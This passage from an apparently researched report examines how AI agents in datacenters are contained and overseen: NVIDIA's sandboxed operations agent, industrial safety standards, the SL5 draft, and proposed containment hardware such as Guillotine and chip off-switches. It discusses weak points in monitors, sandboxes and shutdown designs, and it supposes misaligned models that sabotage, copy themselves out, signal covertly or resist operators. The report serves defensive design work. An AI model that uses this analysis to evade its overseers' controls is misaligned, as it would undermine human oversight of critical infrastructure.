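The agent runs on NVIDIA's production clusters and uses language models that NVIDIA hosts locally, which avoids sending operational data to an outside company. However, an agent that runs on the cluster it diagnoses may stop working when the cluster does, as Facebook's repair tools did in 2021.

NVIDIA says it learned from using the system that read-only investigation builds trust, and that engineers should be able to review the evidence before they act. Keeping the agent read-only seems to be more a choice about how to use it than a limit of its design, because NVIDIA's diagram shows the system running commands to resolve problems as well as producing diagnoses and dashboards. In the diagram, either an engineer or another agent can start this process. NVIDIA doesn't report how often the agent runs such commands on NVIDIA's own clusters, or who approves them.

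Several controls limit what the agent can reach. Each tool offers a set of approved operations, and permissions can confine an agent to one customer's part of a shared cluster. The agent also runs in a sandbox called OpenShell. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor program outside the agent's workload checks the agent's outgoing requests and can let it read through an interface but not write through it. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and keys, so the agent never has them. NVIDIA says the security policies are out of the agent's reach.

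This arrangement is sensible, and withholding the credentials is probably its best feature. But the supervisor is still software, and NVIDIA installs the sandbox and the agent on the same platform, Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers. One of the specialized agents also deals with Kubernetes itself, so whether the policies stay out of reach depends on who is allowed to change Kubernetes settings. NVIDIA has not published a test of the sandbox against an agent trying to escape.

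### Leak responses that don't use an AI agent

Mission Control, NVIDIA's software for running AI datacenters, has more direct control over equipment than the operations agent does in its read-only role. It can stop jobs, power off servers and send the BMS requests to cut a rack's electricity and close its coolant valves. But it follows rules that an administrator has set in advance and isn't an AI agent.

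Under the default rules in NVIDIA's manual (2025), if one or two devices leak, the software powers off only those devices. If three or more leak in one rack, it powers off the whole rack and isolates its electricity and coolant. Five leaking devices in a row of racks, seven in a room or eleven in a building trigger rules with a wider scope. Administrators can change the numbers, add a delay or remove a rule.

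Staff can read and test such rules before an accident, and the software will respond to the same readings the same way every time. But a threshold set too low could shut down a row because of a few bad sensors, and the damage from a false alarm grows with the scope of the response. NVIDIA recommends an on-site inspection for suspected sensor faults, but the software first has to detect that a reading is false.

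Mission Control can also restart failed jobs and carry out some hardware repairs automatically. NVIDIA's hardware recovery tool lets administrators cap the number of machines that one action may affect. A similar cap would be useful for AI agents too, because administrators can set it by deciding how much of the datacenter they are prepared to lose at once, without having to predict what the agent will get wrong.

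### Agents that operate building equipment

Honeywell is one of two companies now selling AI agents that can act on building equipment. Its Forge Cognition, released in October 2026, combines agents with a simulation of the building. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports that customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and that operators can override it at any time. Honeywell is piloting it at NVIDIA's Voyager campus, a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore, an American university and two of its own campuses. None of these is a datacenter, and the announcement doesn't specify which mode the pilots use.

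Willow, which makes software for managing buildings, offers "control agents" that test equipment and adjust it to suit schedules or occupancy. Each customer decides whether an agent must ask for approval or may act alone. According to Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026), customers also get approval thresholds, human override, a way to undo changes and a full record of actions. AI agents from other companies can connect to Willow's data under the same thresholds and record-keeping.

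Willow says its reach extends "from the data hall to the building envelope" and that its new features are live in the buildings of Fortune 100 companies. It doesn't say how many of those customers let the agents act without approval, or whether any of the buildings is a datacenter. Its main example is Dallas-Fort Worth airport, which saved nearly $4 million in a year by finding faults earlier and postponing replacements. Those savings came from better information, so they aren't evidence that autonomous control works.

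Both accounts come from company announcements. They show that a datacenter owner could now buy an agent with authority over cooling, but not how well the overrides and limits work when an agent makes a serious mistake.

### What operators would allow

The best evidence about the wider industry comes from the Uptime Institute, which certifies datacenters and advises their owners. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked owners and operators which decisions they would let a properly trained AI system make. The survey ran online in April and May, and 613 people answered this question, compared with 630 the year before.

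| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints within a fixed range | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Support for letting AI act drops by more than half when the task goes from analyzing alarms to adjusting setpoints, and roughly halves again for changing configurations. Most shifts in support since 2025 are small and may not mean much.

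The question was about what people would allow, so the 31% is not the share of datacenters where AI controls the cooling. It also didn't distinguish a narrow controller like Google's from a language model with access to tools, and people might trust one and not the other. The sample is also mostly ordinary datacenters. Only 24% of respondents had any racks drawing 30 kilowatts or more, while the AI rack in the previous section's example draws 120. Companies that build AI may be considerably more willing to let it run their datacenters.

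Engineers who keep computing services running make a similar distinction. The Next Platform's *SREs To AI Agents* (2026) contrasts trusting an agent to summarize users' complaints about an outage with trusting it to fix the outage.

Many companies may already have given agents more authority over software than datacenter operators would give them over equipment. A Palo Alto Networks survey, covered in *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026), found that businesses let agents change code and live systems but can't easily trace what the agents did or stop them quickly. Telecom companies gave agents the most freedom and worried the least, although they also had the tightest controls on how software reaches their live systems. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it benefits if readers find these results alarming. The survey covers businesses in general,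 not datacenter equipment.

### The case for connecting the systems

Datacenter operators have good reasons to connect computing and facility systems and to give AI some control over both. The most urgent is leaks, because water keeps spreading while teams contact each other. NVIDIA argues that a shared, standard connection can coordinate the response quickly, and that the custom connections operators would otherwise build are hard to maintain as sites grow.

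The energy savings could also be large. Donnellan and colleagues put the industry's average PUE at 1.52, so a site with 100 megawatts of computers uses another 52 megawatts for everything else. If AI reduced that overhead by 15%, as DeepMind reported in 2016, it would save 7.8 megawatts. At a newer site of the same size with a PUE of 1.3, the same percentage would save 4.5 megawatts. The saving might be much smaller in a plant that is already efficient or running near its limit, but even a third as much would be worthwhile at the largest AI campuses.

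Some faults are also hard to diagnose by looking at only one layer. A slow training job may be caused by a network link, a failing chip or the scheduler, and a hot chip may be caused by a pump. NVIDIA says, without giving figures, that its operations agent has found causes that separate tools missed.

Staff shortages strengthen the argument. In the Uptime survey, 53% of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46% in 2025, and 38% lacked electrical skills. O'Brien (2025), in *Agentic AI shows promise — but also carries risk*, suggests that agents could take over tasks for which no skilled person is available, or support operators at stressful times. Human error caused the CME outage, and 89% of operators who had suffered a damaging outage thought that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented theirs. An agent's risk of making mistakes should therefore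 be compared with that of the tired or inexperienced person who would otherwise do the job.

Keeping people in charge of every step also has drawbacks. Google's operators got tired of carrying out the AI's recommendations, and a person who approves hundreds of them a week will probably stop checking them carefully.

### How much of this needs an agent in command

Most of these benefits don't require an agent that can issue commands. To find a fault that spans several layers, an agent only needs permission to read all of them, and an engineer can then make the repair. NVIDIA's own agent works this way. Leaks must be stopped quickly, but Mission Control's preset rules already do this, probably faster than a language model could, because the model would need time to interpret the alarms and decide what to do.

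Energy savings are the strongest case for direct control because they depend on frequent adjustments. A narrow controller can make those adjustments, as Google's did. It needs access to a limited set of setpoints and no access to breakers, firmware or logs.

When a failure develops slowly, an agent has time to warn a person who can act. The trouble at CME's datacenter, for example, built up over about half a day. An agent with authority to act would be most valuable for problems that develop too quickly for a person to handle and are too unusual for a preset rule, but it would be working in conditions that nobody had tested. There is no public data on how common these problems are. If they cause a large share of serious outages, the case for limiting agents to reading and advising will be much weaker.

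The risks O'Brien lists support caution for now. Language models can give wrong answers even when their training data is good, and O'Brien expects operators will need to test agents extensively away from live equipment. Many of the benefits were still theoretical when that analysis appeared in February 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, but published results from datacenters remain scarce. Donnellan and colleagues say the few organizations with experience are reluctant to share it because they don't want to give away an advantage.

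Restricting agents to advice works only if someone can judge the advice. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) warns that AI tools may erode their users' skills. In the 2026 survey, 40% of operators expected AI to reduce human error, down from 51% a year earlier. A datacenter that adopts an agent because it can't hire enough electricians may have no one who can tell when the agent's advice about a breaker is wrong. Its owner might be safer giving a narrow controller a small range of settings, with limits enforced by separate equipment, than asking an overworked technician to approve everything a more general agent suggests.

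## What safety and security standards require

Standards record what specialists could agree on. Most come from engineers, regulators and suppliers who have seen accidents and attacks, and some of those suppliers sell the equipment that the standard recommends. Few standards are based on experiments like the ones with 27 programs. They are therefore good evidence of what experienced people worry about, but weaker evidence that the recommended measures work. Standards also differ in how binding they are. A nuclear regulator can refuse to license a plant, while most of what governments have published about AI in industrial equipment is advice.

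### Chemical plants

IEC 61511, the source of the four tests for a protection layer, comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose committees include plant operators, equipment makers and regulators. The standard is formally voluntary, but safety regulators often treat it as the benchmark for good practice, so a company that departs from it may have to justify its alternative.

Under the standard, a plant should keep its safety instrumented system (SIS) separate from the control system, but sharing isn't banned. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from a cross-industry group, lists five reasons for separation. The first is to reduce common-cause failures. Separation also lets engineers change the control system, which they do far more often than they change the SIS, without disturbing the safety program. It also makes the SIS easier to test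 and secure, and quicker to analyze.

The association describes four kinds of design:

| Design | What the control system and the SIS share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing, and they often come from different suppliers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineers' workstation |
| Common | The controller itself |

In 2017, integrated designs were spreading, but common designs were still rare. The Saudi refinery that attackers broke into that year had something close to an integrated design with a shared workstation. According to the association, such a workstation normally has access protection to prevent "inadvertent" changes to the SIS. That protection would stop a careless engineer but not necessarily an intruder. The association also warns that security risks grow with integration. Its guidance is dated December 2017, the month FireEye and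 Dragos published their analyses of the attack.

A building management system (BMS) that checks an AI agent's requests inside its own software resembles the common design, which the association says may need significant extra technical and organizational measures.

The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016, added security requirements. Control Global's *Secure the SIS* (2017), a trade magazine article, explains that the first edition mostly addressed threats from inside the company, such as unauthorized or undocumented changes. Engineers had known since the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, a British chemical plant, that a badly managed change could be disastrous. The usual protections were locked cabinets, passwords and key switches, but a key switch doesn't prevent changes if staff leave it in the programming position, as they did on some of the Saudi refinery's controllers.

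Under the new edition, the plant's owner has to assess the security risks to the SIS and design it to withstand them. The owner lists every device and connection, works out how someone could exploit them, estimates the likelihood and consequences, and decides what further protection to add. An attack on the control system can start a dangerous event and disable its alarm, leaving the SIS and then the mechanical safeguards to respond. If the attack also reaches the SIS, only the mechanical safeguards remain.

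The weak point of these assessments is estimating likelihood. Control Global says engineers don't have enough information to say how often a particular attack will occur or how often the defenses will stop it. As a result, they may choose a cautious design or use a probability with no solid engineering behind it. An assessment of an AI agent would have the same problem, with even less history to draw on.

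### Nuclear plants

US nuclear rules are stricter and have the force of law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 10 CFR 73.54, adopted in 2009, requires power reactor operators to protect the computers used for safety, security and emergency response against cyberattack. In 2003, a worm had disabled the safety display at the Davis-Besse plant.

The commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable way to comply. It sorts a plant's computers into levels, with safety and security systems in the innermost one. Data may flow outward from the two innermost levels, but systems in the outer levels may not send data into them. Operators can propose another method but must convince the commission that it works.

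A hardware device called a data diode can enforce this rule. In a typical design, an optical fiber connects a light source on the protected side to a light detector on the outer side. The outer side has no light source and the protected side has no detector, so readings can leave through the fiber but commands cannot enter through it, whatever passwords or software an intruder controls. A firewall can also block commands, but an administrator can change its rules, and the attackers in Poland had administrator rights on the firewalls of the wind and solar farms.

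The receiving side of a data diode can't confirm that a message arrived or request it again, so the sender has to repeat important data or add error-correction data. Nobody can use the link to make repairs from outside. A diode also doesn't ensure that the readings are true or protect against a forgotten second connection.

In 2009, the British, French and Finnish nuclear regulators issued a joint statement objecting that the control and safety systems in the EPR, a new reactor from the French company Areva, were too closely interconnected. A safety system that protects against a failure of the control system should not fail along with it, and the original design didn't meet that principle.

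Changes followed, including software-free backup safety systems in the British and Finnish versions. A programming error in the main safety computers could not disable these backups. The regulators required the designer to show that the systems were independent, without waiting for an accident or for proof that the computers would fail together. That is reasonable when the failure would be catastrophic and the probability of a shared software fault is so hard to measure.

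### AI in industrial equipment

The most direct official advice on AI and operational technology (OT) is the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA wrote it with Australia's cybersecurity agency and seven others, including the NSA and agencies from Britain, Canada and Germany. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed. The guidance applies to datacenters as well as factories because its definition of OT includes building management systems.

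Its four principles are that owners should understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether a job needs AI at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. NSA (2025) summarizes the second principle as using AI only when its clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT because they can make up plausible but false information. The guidance defines safety as physical safety, meaning the prevention of harm to people or property. Deciding whether to ignore a high-temperature alarm would clearly be a safety decision, while choosing a slightly warmer coolant setting within fixed limits might not be.

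For other decisions the guidance is less strict. It advises owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. According to the guidance, language models will likely work mainly in business networks, possibly on data exported from operational technology, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machines. An agent that sends requests to a cooling system does not fit this pattern.

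The guidance states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Staff should therefore know how to run the equipment without AI and how to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. The operators at Natanz, for example, could have listened to the centrifuges. The guidance also recommends recording an AI system's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. This would help staff tell an agent's command from a colleague's after an unexplained shutdown.

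CISA and its partners prefer "push-based" designs for supplying AI systems with data from operational technology (OT) networks. The OT side starts each transfer and sends the needed data to a separate place, so the AI system never has a standing connection into the OT network. This is weaker than a data diode unless the hardware also enforces the direction, because an ordinary two-way link can still carry replies. The guidance recommends one-way transfers for data going to business networks.

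The guidance gives the most detail on the least powerful uses of AI. Its main example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. It also acknowledges that international AI standards mostly cover IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, contains no requirements. It classifies AI by how close it is to a safety function and by whether existing safety standards can cover the technology. In the most distant category, the AI is separated enough that it cannot affect the safety function. This is probably the only category in which a datacenter owner could comfortably place a language model today, and the owner would have to show that the separation was real. The standards bodies have been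 working on a more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

US agencies published CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* in April 2026. Zero trust means assuming that an intruder is already on the internal network, and not trusting a user or device merely because it is there. The guide is mainly for federal agencies, though anyone can use it. It recommends separating control systems from safety systems, keeping the login systems for IT and operational technology apart, and using data diodes among other barriers. Each part of the network should be able to keep its critical functions running without the others.

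The guide also warns that network separation can fail, because people can bridge an air gap, often with a portable drive, or misconfigure a virtual network. It advises against buying equipment that is secure only if the network around it stays isolated. Assuming an intruder is already inside makes sense for AI agents, since an agent that works in a datacenter has a legitimate login from the start. However, the guide's examples of threats are states, criminal groups and human insiders.

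### AI datacenters

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding proposal for AI datacenters. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The standard is designed to stop the most important operations of the most capable states, and it assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft, version 0.1, is voluntary and is meant to let AI companies reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029.

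The network in this design has no connection to any outside network. Within it, separate enclaves hold the systems with direct access to a protected model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. All equipment on the network is in "Red Zones", hardened rooms where two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times. "Black Zones" can be in the same building but have no network path to protected information. Enclaves may run only digitally signed code that has passed testing. Traffic between sites goes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one isn't enough to expose the traffic.

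Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The time needed to steal a model is at least

time = size of the model ÷ maximum data rate

In a hypothetical example, stealing a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) at a limit of one million bits per second would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The limit works even if nobody notices the attempt. But it does little to protect the cooling system, because a harmful command may be only a few bytes long.

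The draft treats misaligned models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a kind of insider threat. It claims that the defenses against them largely overlap with those against states, and leaves measures specific to misaligned models to later versions. The claim is convincing for theft, because the data has to cross the same boundary whoever sends it. It is less convincing for control of the infrastructure, because the model runs inside the Red Zone and is already past most of the barriers.

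The draft by Thiergart and colleagues says little about power and cooling. It requires that pipes, ducts and cables leave no gaps in the walls of a Red Zone, and that power conditioning prevent an eavesdropper from learning anything from the power line. It lists the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression between Red Zones as an open question. It doesn't specify who or what may command the pumps and breakers, although later versions are supposed to draw on broader government security rules.

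*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a US government draft, also covers only the computing environment and leaves the operational technology (OT) for power and cooling to a separate effort. NIST published the draft in July and held a workshop that month that included a session on that equipment (NIST, 2026). The draft describes autonomous agents as "insiders" and warns about the risks of baseboard management controllers (BMCs). It also recommends human approval for critical actions, but its example is the release of an AI model, not a change to power or cooling equipment.

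Guo and Tomlinson say that AI datacenters lack established security standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, similarly reviewed widely used security standards and found that none were designed for AI training. It recommends treating the management network as one of the most sensitive parts of a site, because an intruder there could spread across the cluster.

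The new standards are splitting between information technology (IT) and operational technology (OT), as the teams traditionally have. An agent with access to both kinds of system could comply with each standard without anyone checking what it could do with the combined access.

### When the danger is the computing itself

| Document | Main danger it assumes |
|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Equipment faults and human error, with deliberate attacks added in 2016 |
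| US nuclear rules | Human attackers |
| CISA's AI guidance | Mistakes by AI, and people who manipulate it |
| CISA's zero trust guide | Intruders and human insiders |
| SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues | State attackers, with misaligned models as a secondary threat |
| NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson | Outside attackers, other customers and insiders, including AI agents |

The controls in almost all these documents apply to messages, code or people. But an agent that schedules jobs can strain the power and cooling systems without sending them a command. For example, it could make a hall full of chips start or stop all at once, and a data diode that protects the building management system from false instructions would not prevent that.

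Two of the documents come close to treating the computing load as an adversary. Guo and Tomlinson list "malicious power/thermal attacks" among the things customers sharing a datacenter might do to one another, but don't go into detail. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced model could vary its hardware's electromagnetic emissions to send secret messages. They require shielded racks for the most sensitive systems, which would keep information from leaking out but wouldn't protect the datacenter's physical plant.

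IEC 61511's method could be extended to this problem more easily than its wording suggests. An analyst would list a sudden change in computing load as an event that could start an accident, then identify which safeguards would work without the job scheduler. Breakers and thermal cut-outs work the same way whether an agent, an attacker or a software bug caused the surge. Since nobody can say how often an agent would cause a surge, the analyst would do better to assume it will happen and check that the plant can handle the largest change in load the chips can produce.

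Rules written for human insiders are harder to adapt to AI agents. The SL5 draft relies on background checks, interviews and travel reports, and requires repeat screening at least every 13 months for the most sensitive jobs. An AI model has no travel history, and its behavior can change with the next version. The two-person rule works because two people are unlikely to have the same bad intention or make the same mistake. It would lose much of its value if two copies of one model gave both approvals.

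### Cost and lost flexibility

Strict separation can interfere with a datacenter's main work. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted drives. Their speculative solution is to exchange training results by courier once a day, which many companies would find unacceptable.

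However, that cost comes from protecting the weights against theft. A company could isolate its cooling controls without changing its research network. This would be much cheaper than meeting the whole SL5 draft, and would address a different risk.

One-way links threaten flexibility more directly, because an agent couldn't use them to adjust the cooling. They would still carry most facility data, which goes to dashboards and archives that send nothing back. The two important losses would be an agent's setpoint requests and server software's requests to isolate a leaking rack. The BMS could still respond to its own leak sensors, but it might miss a leak that only a server had detected. A separate wire that can carry only a leak alarm could keep that function without opening a general route in.

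The energy savings are harder to keep. Operators could enter an agent's recommendations by hand, but Google's operators found this tiresome. They could also run a small optimizer on the protected side. CISA's AI guidance notes that some modern controllers already run simple predictive models locally, and such a model wouldn't need a connection from outside. But it would have less information about upcoming jobs than an agent with access to the scheduler, so it might react too late to a surge of heat.

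Some engineers would question whether separate products are safer. The 61508 Association points out that buying from two suppliers protects only implicitly against shared faults, while the supplier of an integrated system has to address them explicitly and have an outside body certify the result. This is a fair point, especially for an owner with few specialists. But the certificate doesn't cover the staff who maintain the product, and the association warns that one team may make the same mistakes in both halves of an integrated system.

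Separation can also cause delays in an emergency. The US government's standard text on two-person approval, which the SL5 draft reproduces, tells organizations to consider this risk when safety requires an immediate response. CISA's zero trust guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests temporary accounts that staff audit closely. An operator could follow both by requiring two people's approval to change a safety limit or install firmware, but letting one person stop a machine.

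The cost of replacing old equipment is a serious obstacle in many industries, where controllers may stay in service for decades and are hard to take offline. It is a weaker objection for the AI campuses now under construction, because their owners can still choose where the cables go, which controllers accept remote updates and whether the safety equipment has its own sensors. Changing any of this once the servers are running would cost far more.

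## Proposed designs for isolating and shutting down AI hardware

Researchers have proposed hardware that could confine or stop an AI model even if the model had taken over the software around it. The two most detailed proposals are Guillotine, a specialized computer, and the embedded off-switch, a specialized chip. Both are designs on paper, and no one appears to have published tests of a working version. We can therefore check whether their parts would depend on one another, but not how often they would fail when needed, trip needlessly or slow down ordinary work. Mickens and colleagues, who designed Guillotine, call their discussion speculative because the kind of AI they want to confine did not exist when they wrote it.

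### A separate processor for the supervisor

Cloud companies keep their customers' programs apart with a hypervisor, software that controls what each program can reach. An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the programs it confines, and the traces it leaves in this shared hardware can sometimes give a program information about it. Mickens and colleagues want to prevent this because an AI model might use that information to escape.

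Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate cores and separate memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model's cores, read and change their memory, run them one instruction at a time or turn them off. The model's cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory. The model also cannot create new program code while it runs, a restriction meant to stop it from improving itself.

A model inside Guillotine cannot use a GPU, a disk or a network directly. It writes a request into memory it shares with the hypervisor. The hypervisor examines the request, carries it out if it seems reasonable, and writes the result back to the same memory. Commands to industrial equipment would also go through the hypervisor, which could log or block them.

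The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model works normally, and the hypervisor handles its requests |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts what the model receives or sends, or keeps more detailed logs |
| Severed | The model cannot communicate with anything but stays powered, so that investigators can examine it |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and the network and power cables disconnect in a way that staff can reverse |
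| Decapitation | As offline, but the system damages the cables, so staff must replace them before a restart |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines, the cables and the cooling |

Seven administrators share a control console that has its own wiring to the hypervisor's cores. Any three of them can tighten the isolation, but loosening it requires five. The hypervisor can start a move to a stricter isolation level by itself, but not to a looser one. The console and the hypervisor exchange a regular signal, and if either stops receiving it, the system goes offline.

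### Parts that could fail together

The voting rule protects against a model that manipulates people. Even if the model persuaded four of the seven administrators to help it, they could not loosen its isolation or stop the other three from tightening it. The rule also makes a needless shutdown more likely, because three mistaken administrators can order one. Mickens and colleagues give the same rule for every stricter level, so three administrators could apparently also order the site's destruction.

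Most of the automatic responses depend on one component, the misbehavior detector, so the six levels are not six separate layers of protection. The detector determines whether the model is doing something dangerous. Mickens and colleagues specify what information it receives but not how it works, and they count it among the parts that the design has to trust. If the detector misses a problem, it won't trigger any of the stricter levels.

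The administrators can act without waiting for the detector, but they would rely largely on logs from the same hypervisor. The regular signal is a more independent trigger, but it only reveals when one side has stopped sending it, and a hypervisor that had wrongly assessed the model would keep sending it. Physically disconnecting the cables is probably the strongest part of the design, because software cannot send data through a disconnected cable. But the console operates the switches that disconnect them, so a fault in the console could affect both the vote and the disconnection.

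Mickens and colleagues suggest that the detector could read the model's internal activity or check its inputs and outputs. Neither method guarantees independence. Gorbett and colleagues found correlated errors even among classifiers that read models' internal activity.

The hypervisor itself may be easier to trust. Mickens and colleagues want a mathematical proof that it is free of certain kinds of bug, which should be more practical because it does less than an ordinary hypervisor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a similar case for a small operating system that only checks compliance with AI rules, though it warns of difficult trade-offs between security and performance. Such a proof would not show that the detector can recognize a harmful command.

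A newer design, *Airlock* (2026), uses more common hardware. It addresses the risk that an agent could compromise its supervisor, then bypass the supervisor's rules or alter its logs. It uses confidential computing, a processor feature that protects a program's memory even from the operating system and hypervisor of the machine it runs on. Scher and Thiergart reported in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that NVIDIA's GPUs already offered a form of this, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-funded government. An operator could probably adopt something like *Airlock* years before processors built for Guillotine were available, but the operator would have to trust the chipmaker's protections.

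### An off-switch inside the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and allows it only while the block has permission. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
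2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authorizer such as a national regulator.
3. The authorizer returns a license with a digital signature that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old license.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

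This is a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless someone acts to keep it running. Petrie chose it because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that has no internet connection and whose location is unknown.

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. Attackers usually need to find only one weakness, but to use a locked chip, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

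That advantage disappears if every block has the same flaw. Petrie therefore recommends putting several designs on one chip, including some that don't use a random number generator, some that use a different type of cryptography and some that use no cryptography. Process engineers also recommend this kind of diversity.

But all the designs depend on the authorizer keeping its keys safe. Someone who stole the keys could unlock every chip that accepted them, and someone who destroyed all copies could permanently disable those chips. Petrie suggests requiring several organizations to cooperate to use the keys, storing backups in different places, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

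Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from using large numbers of chips without permission. An AI agent in its owner's datacenter, however, would be running on chips that already have valid licenses. The authorizer could refuse to renew the licenses, but the agent could keep running until they expired. That could take days, because Petrie recommends licenses long enough that a network failure doesn't halt legitimate work.

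### Cutting power or cables from outside

Petrie acknowledges that the most straightforward way to govern a datacenter's chips is to physically control the datacenter. The embedded switch is for chips that end up in buildings nobody trustworthy controls.

| | Off-switch in the chip | Cutting power or network cables |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every chip with the circuits, wherever it is | Only the machines on that supply or cable |
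| How soon it works | When the current license runs out, perhaps after days | Almost immediately |
| If nobody does anything | The chips stop | The chips keep running |
| Who controls it | Whoever holds the keys | Whoever can operate the switch |

The outside method is also much closer to being ready. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 measures by technological readiness. It rates datacenter-level controls, which include kill switches for chips and limits on the connections between them, as "high", meaning that no technological hurdle remains. Controls built into the hardware are rated "low", the grade for measures without even a working prototype. The grades are preliminary, but they are a strong reason for an operator worried about an agent in its own building to start with the cables and circuit breakers.

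Disconnecting the machines from the network leaves them available for examination, but the model can keep running. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that cutting the power stops the model but may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

At a large site, a sudden power cut also affects the electricity grid. According to *From Grid to Chip* (2026), the loss of demand can raise the grid's frequency and the local voltage. Reconnecting quickly can lower both. The utility therefore needs to know about an emergency shutdown plan for a campus that draws gigawatts, and staff may have to restore the load in stages, as Facebook did after its outage.

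### Emergency shutdown and its side effects

Barnett and colleagues consider emergency shutdown technically straightforward if the dangerous AI is confined to datacenters. They are unsure whether anyone could shut it down if copies have spread to personal computers. For that case, they suggest studying measures such as turning off parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines the pulse and a global internet shutdown as responses to an imminent catastrophe. Either would cause enormous harm to uninvolved people.

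*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) groups such measures into three classes. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The second includes shutting down networks and denying access to computing. The third extends to electricity and factories, and allows catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Losing power alone could endanger people who depend on medical equipment.

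Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from deliberate resistance. Automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly should be enough for accidents, such as agents competing for resources too fast for people to intervene. An AI that works against its operators would adapt to any fixed response, so Gruetzemacher recommends planning a series of escalating steps that people authorize. Automatic breakers are easier to prepare, and they fit the mistakes that an agent in a datacenter seems most likely to make.

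Even a stop within one company can affect more people than intended. Perez describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and worldwide access to the public model returned only on July 1. A datacenter operator would have the same problem if an agent ran on machines shared with other customers and the only switch controlled the whole hall.

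Perez proposes that emergency orders should identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, expire unless renewed, and specify the conditions for restarting. These rules are sensible, but an operator can limit disruption to other users only if it has set up the site so that it can isolate one customer's machines.

Stopping one part of an agent's system may also leave other parts running. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies may control them. If the provider stops the model from answering, instructions the agent has already issued may still be carried out. An agent that loses access to one tool may try another. No shutdown reverses what the agent has already done, so a coolant setpoint it has changed would stay changed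 until someone corrected it.

### Objections to shutdown devices

Critics often object that a device able to turn off thousands of chips is an attractive target for attackers. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that built-in kill switches "create single points of failure". It compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that was designed to let the US government decrypt communications and turned out to have serious flaws. NVIDIA sells the chips and would lose customers who feared a remote switch, but its technical argument is sound for any design that relies on one set of keys.

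Petrie's thousands of blocks address part of this objection, because no single circuit can unlock the chip. Splitting the keys among several organizations also makes theft harder, but it adds organizations whose failure could stop legitimate work. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could do the same. Perez adds that a system should use equipment the agent cannot influence to verify who sent a stop command and whether that person has the authority to send it. A switch that works only inside one building and has no remote control avoids most of the problem, but someone has to be there to operate it.

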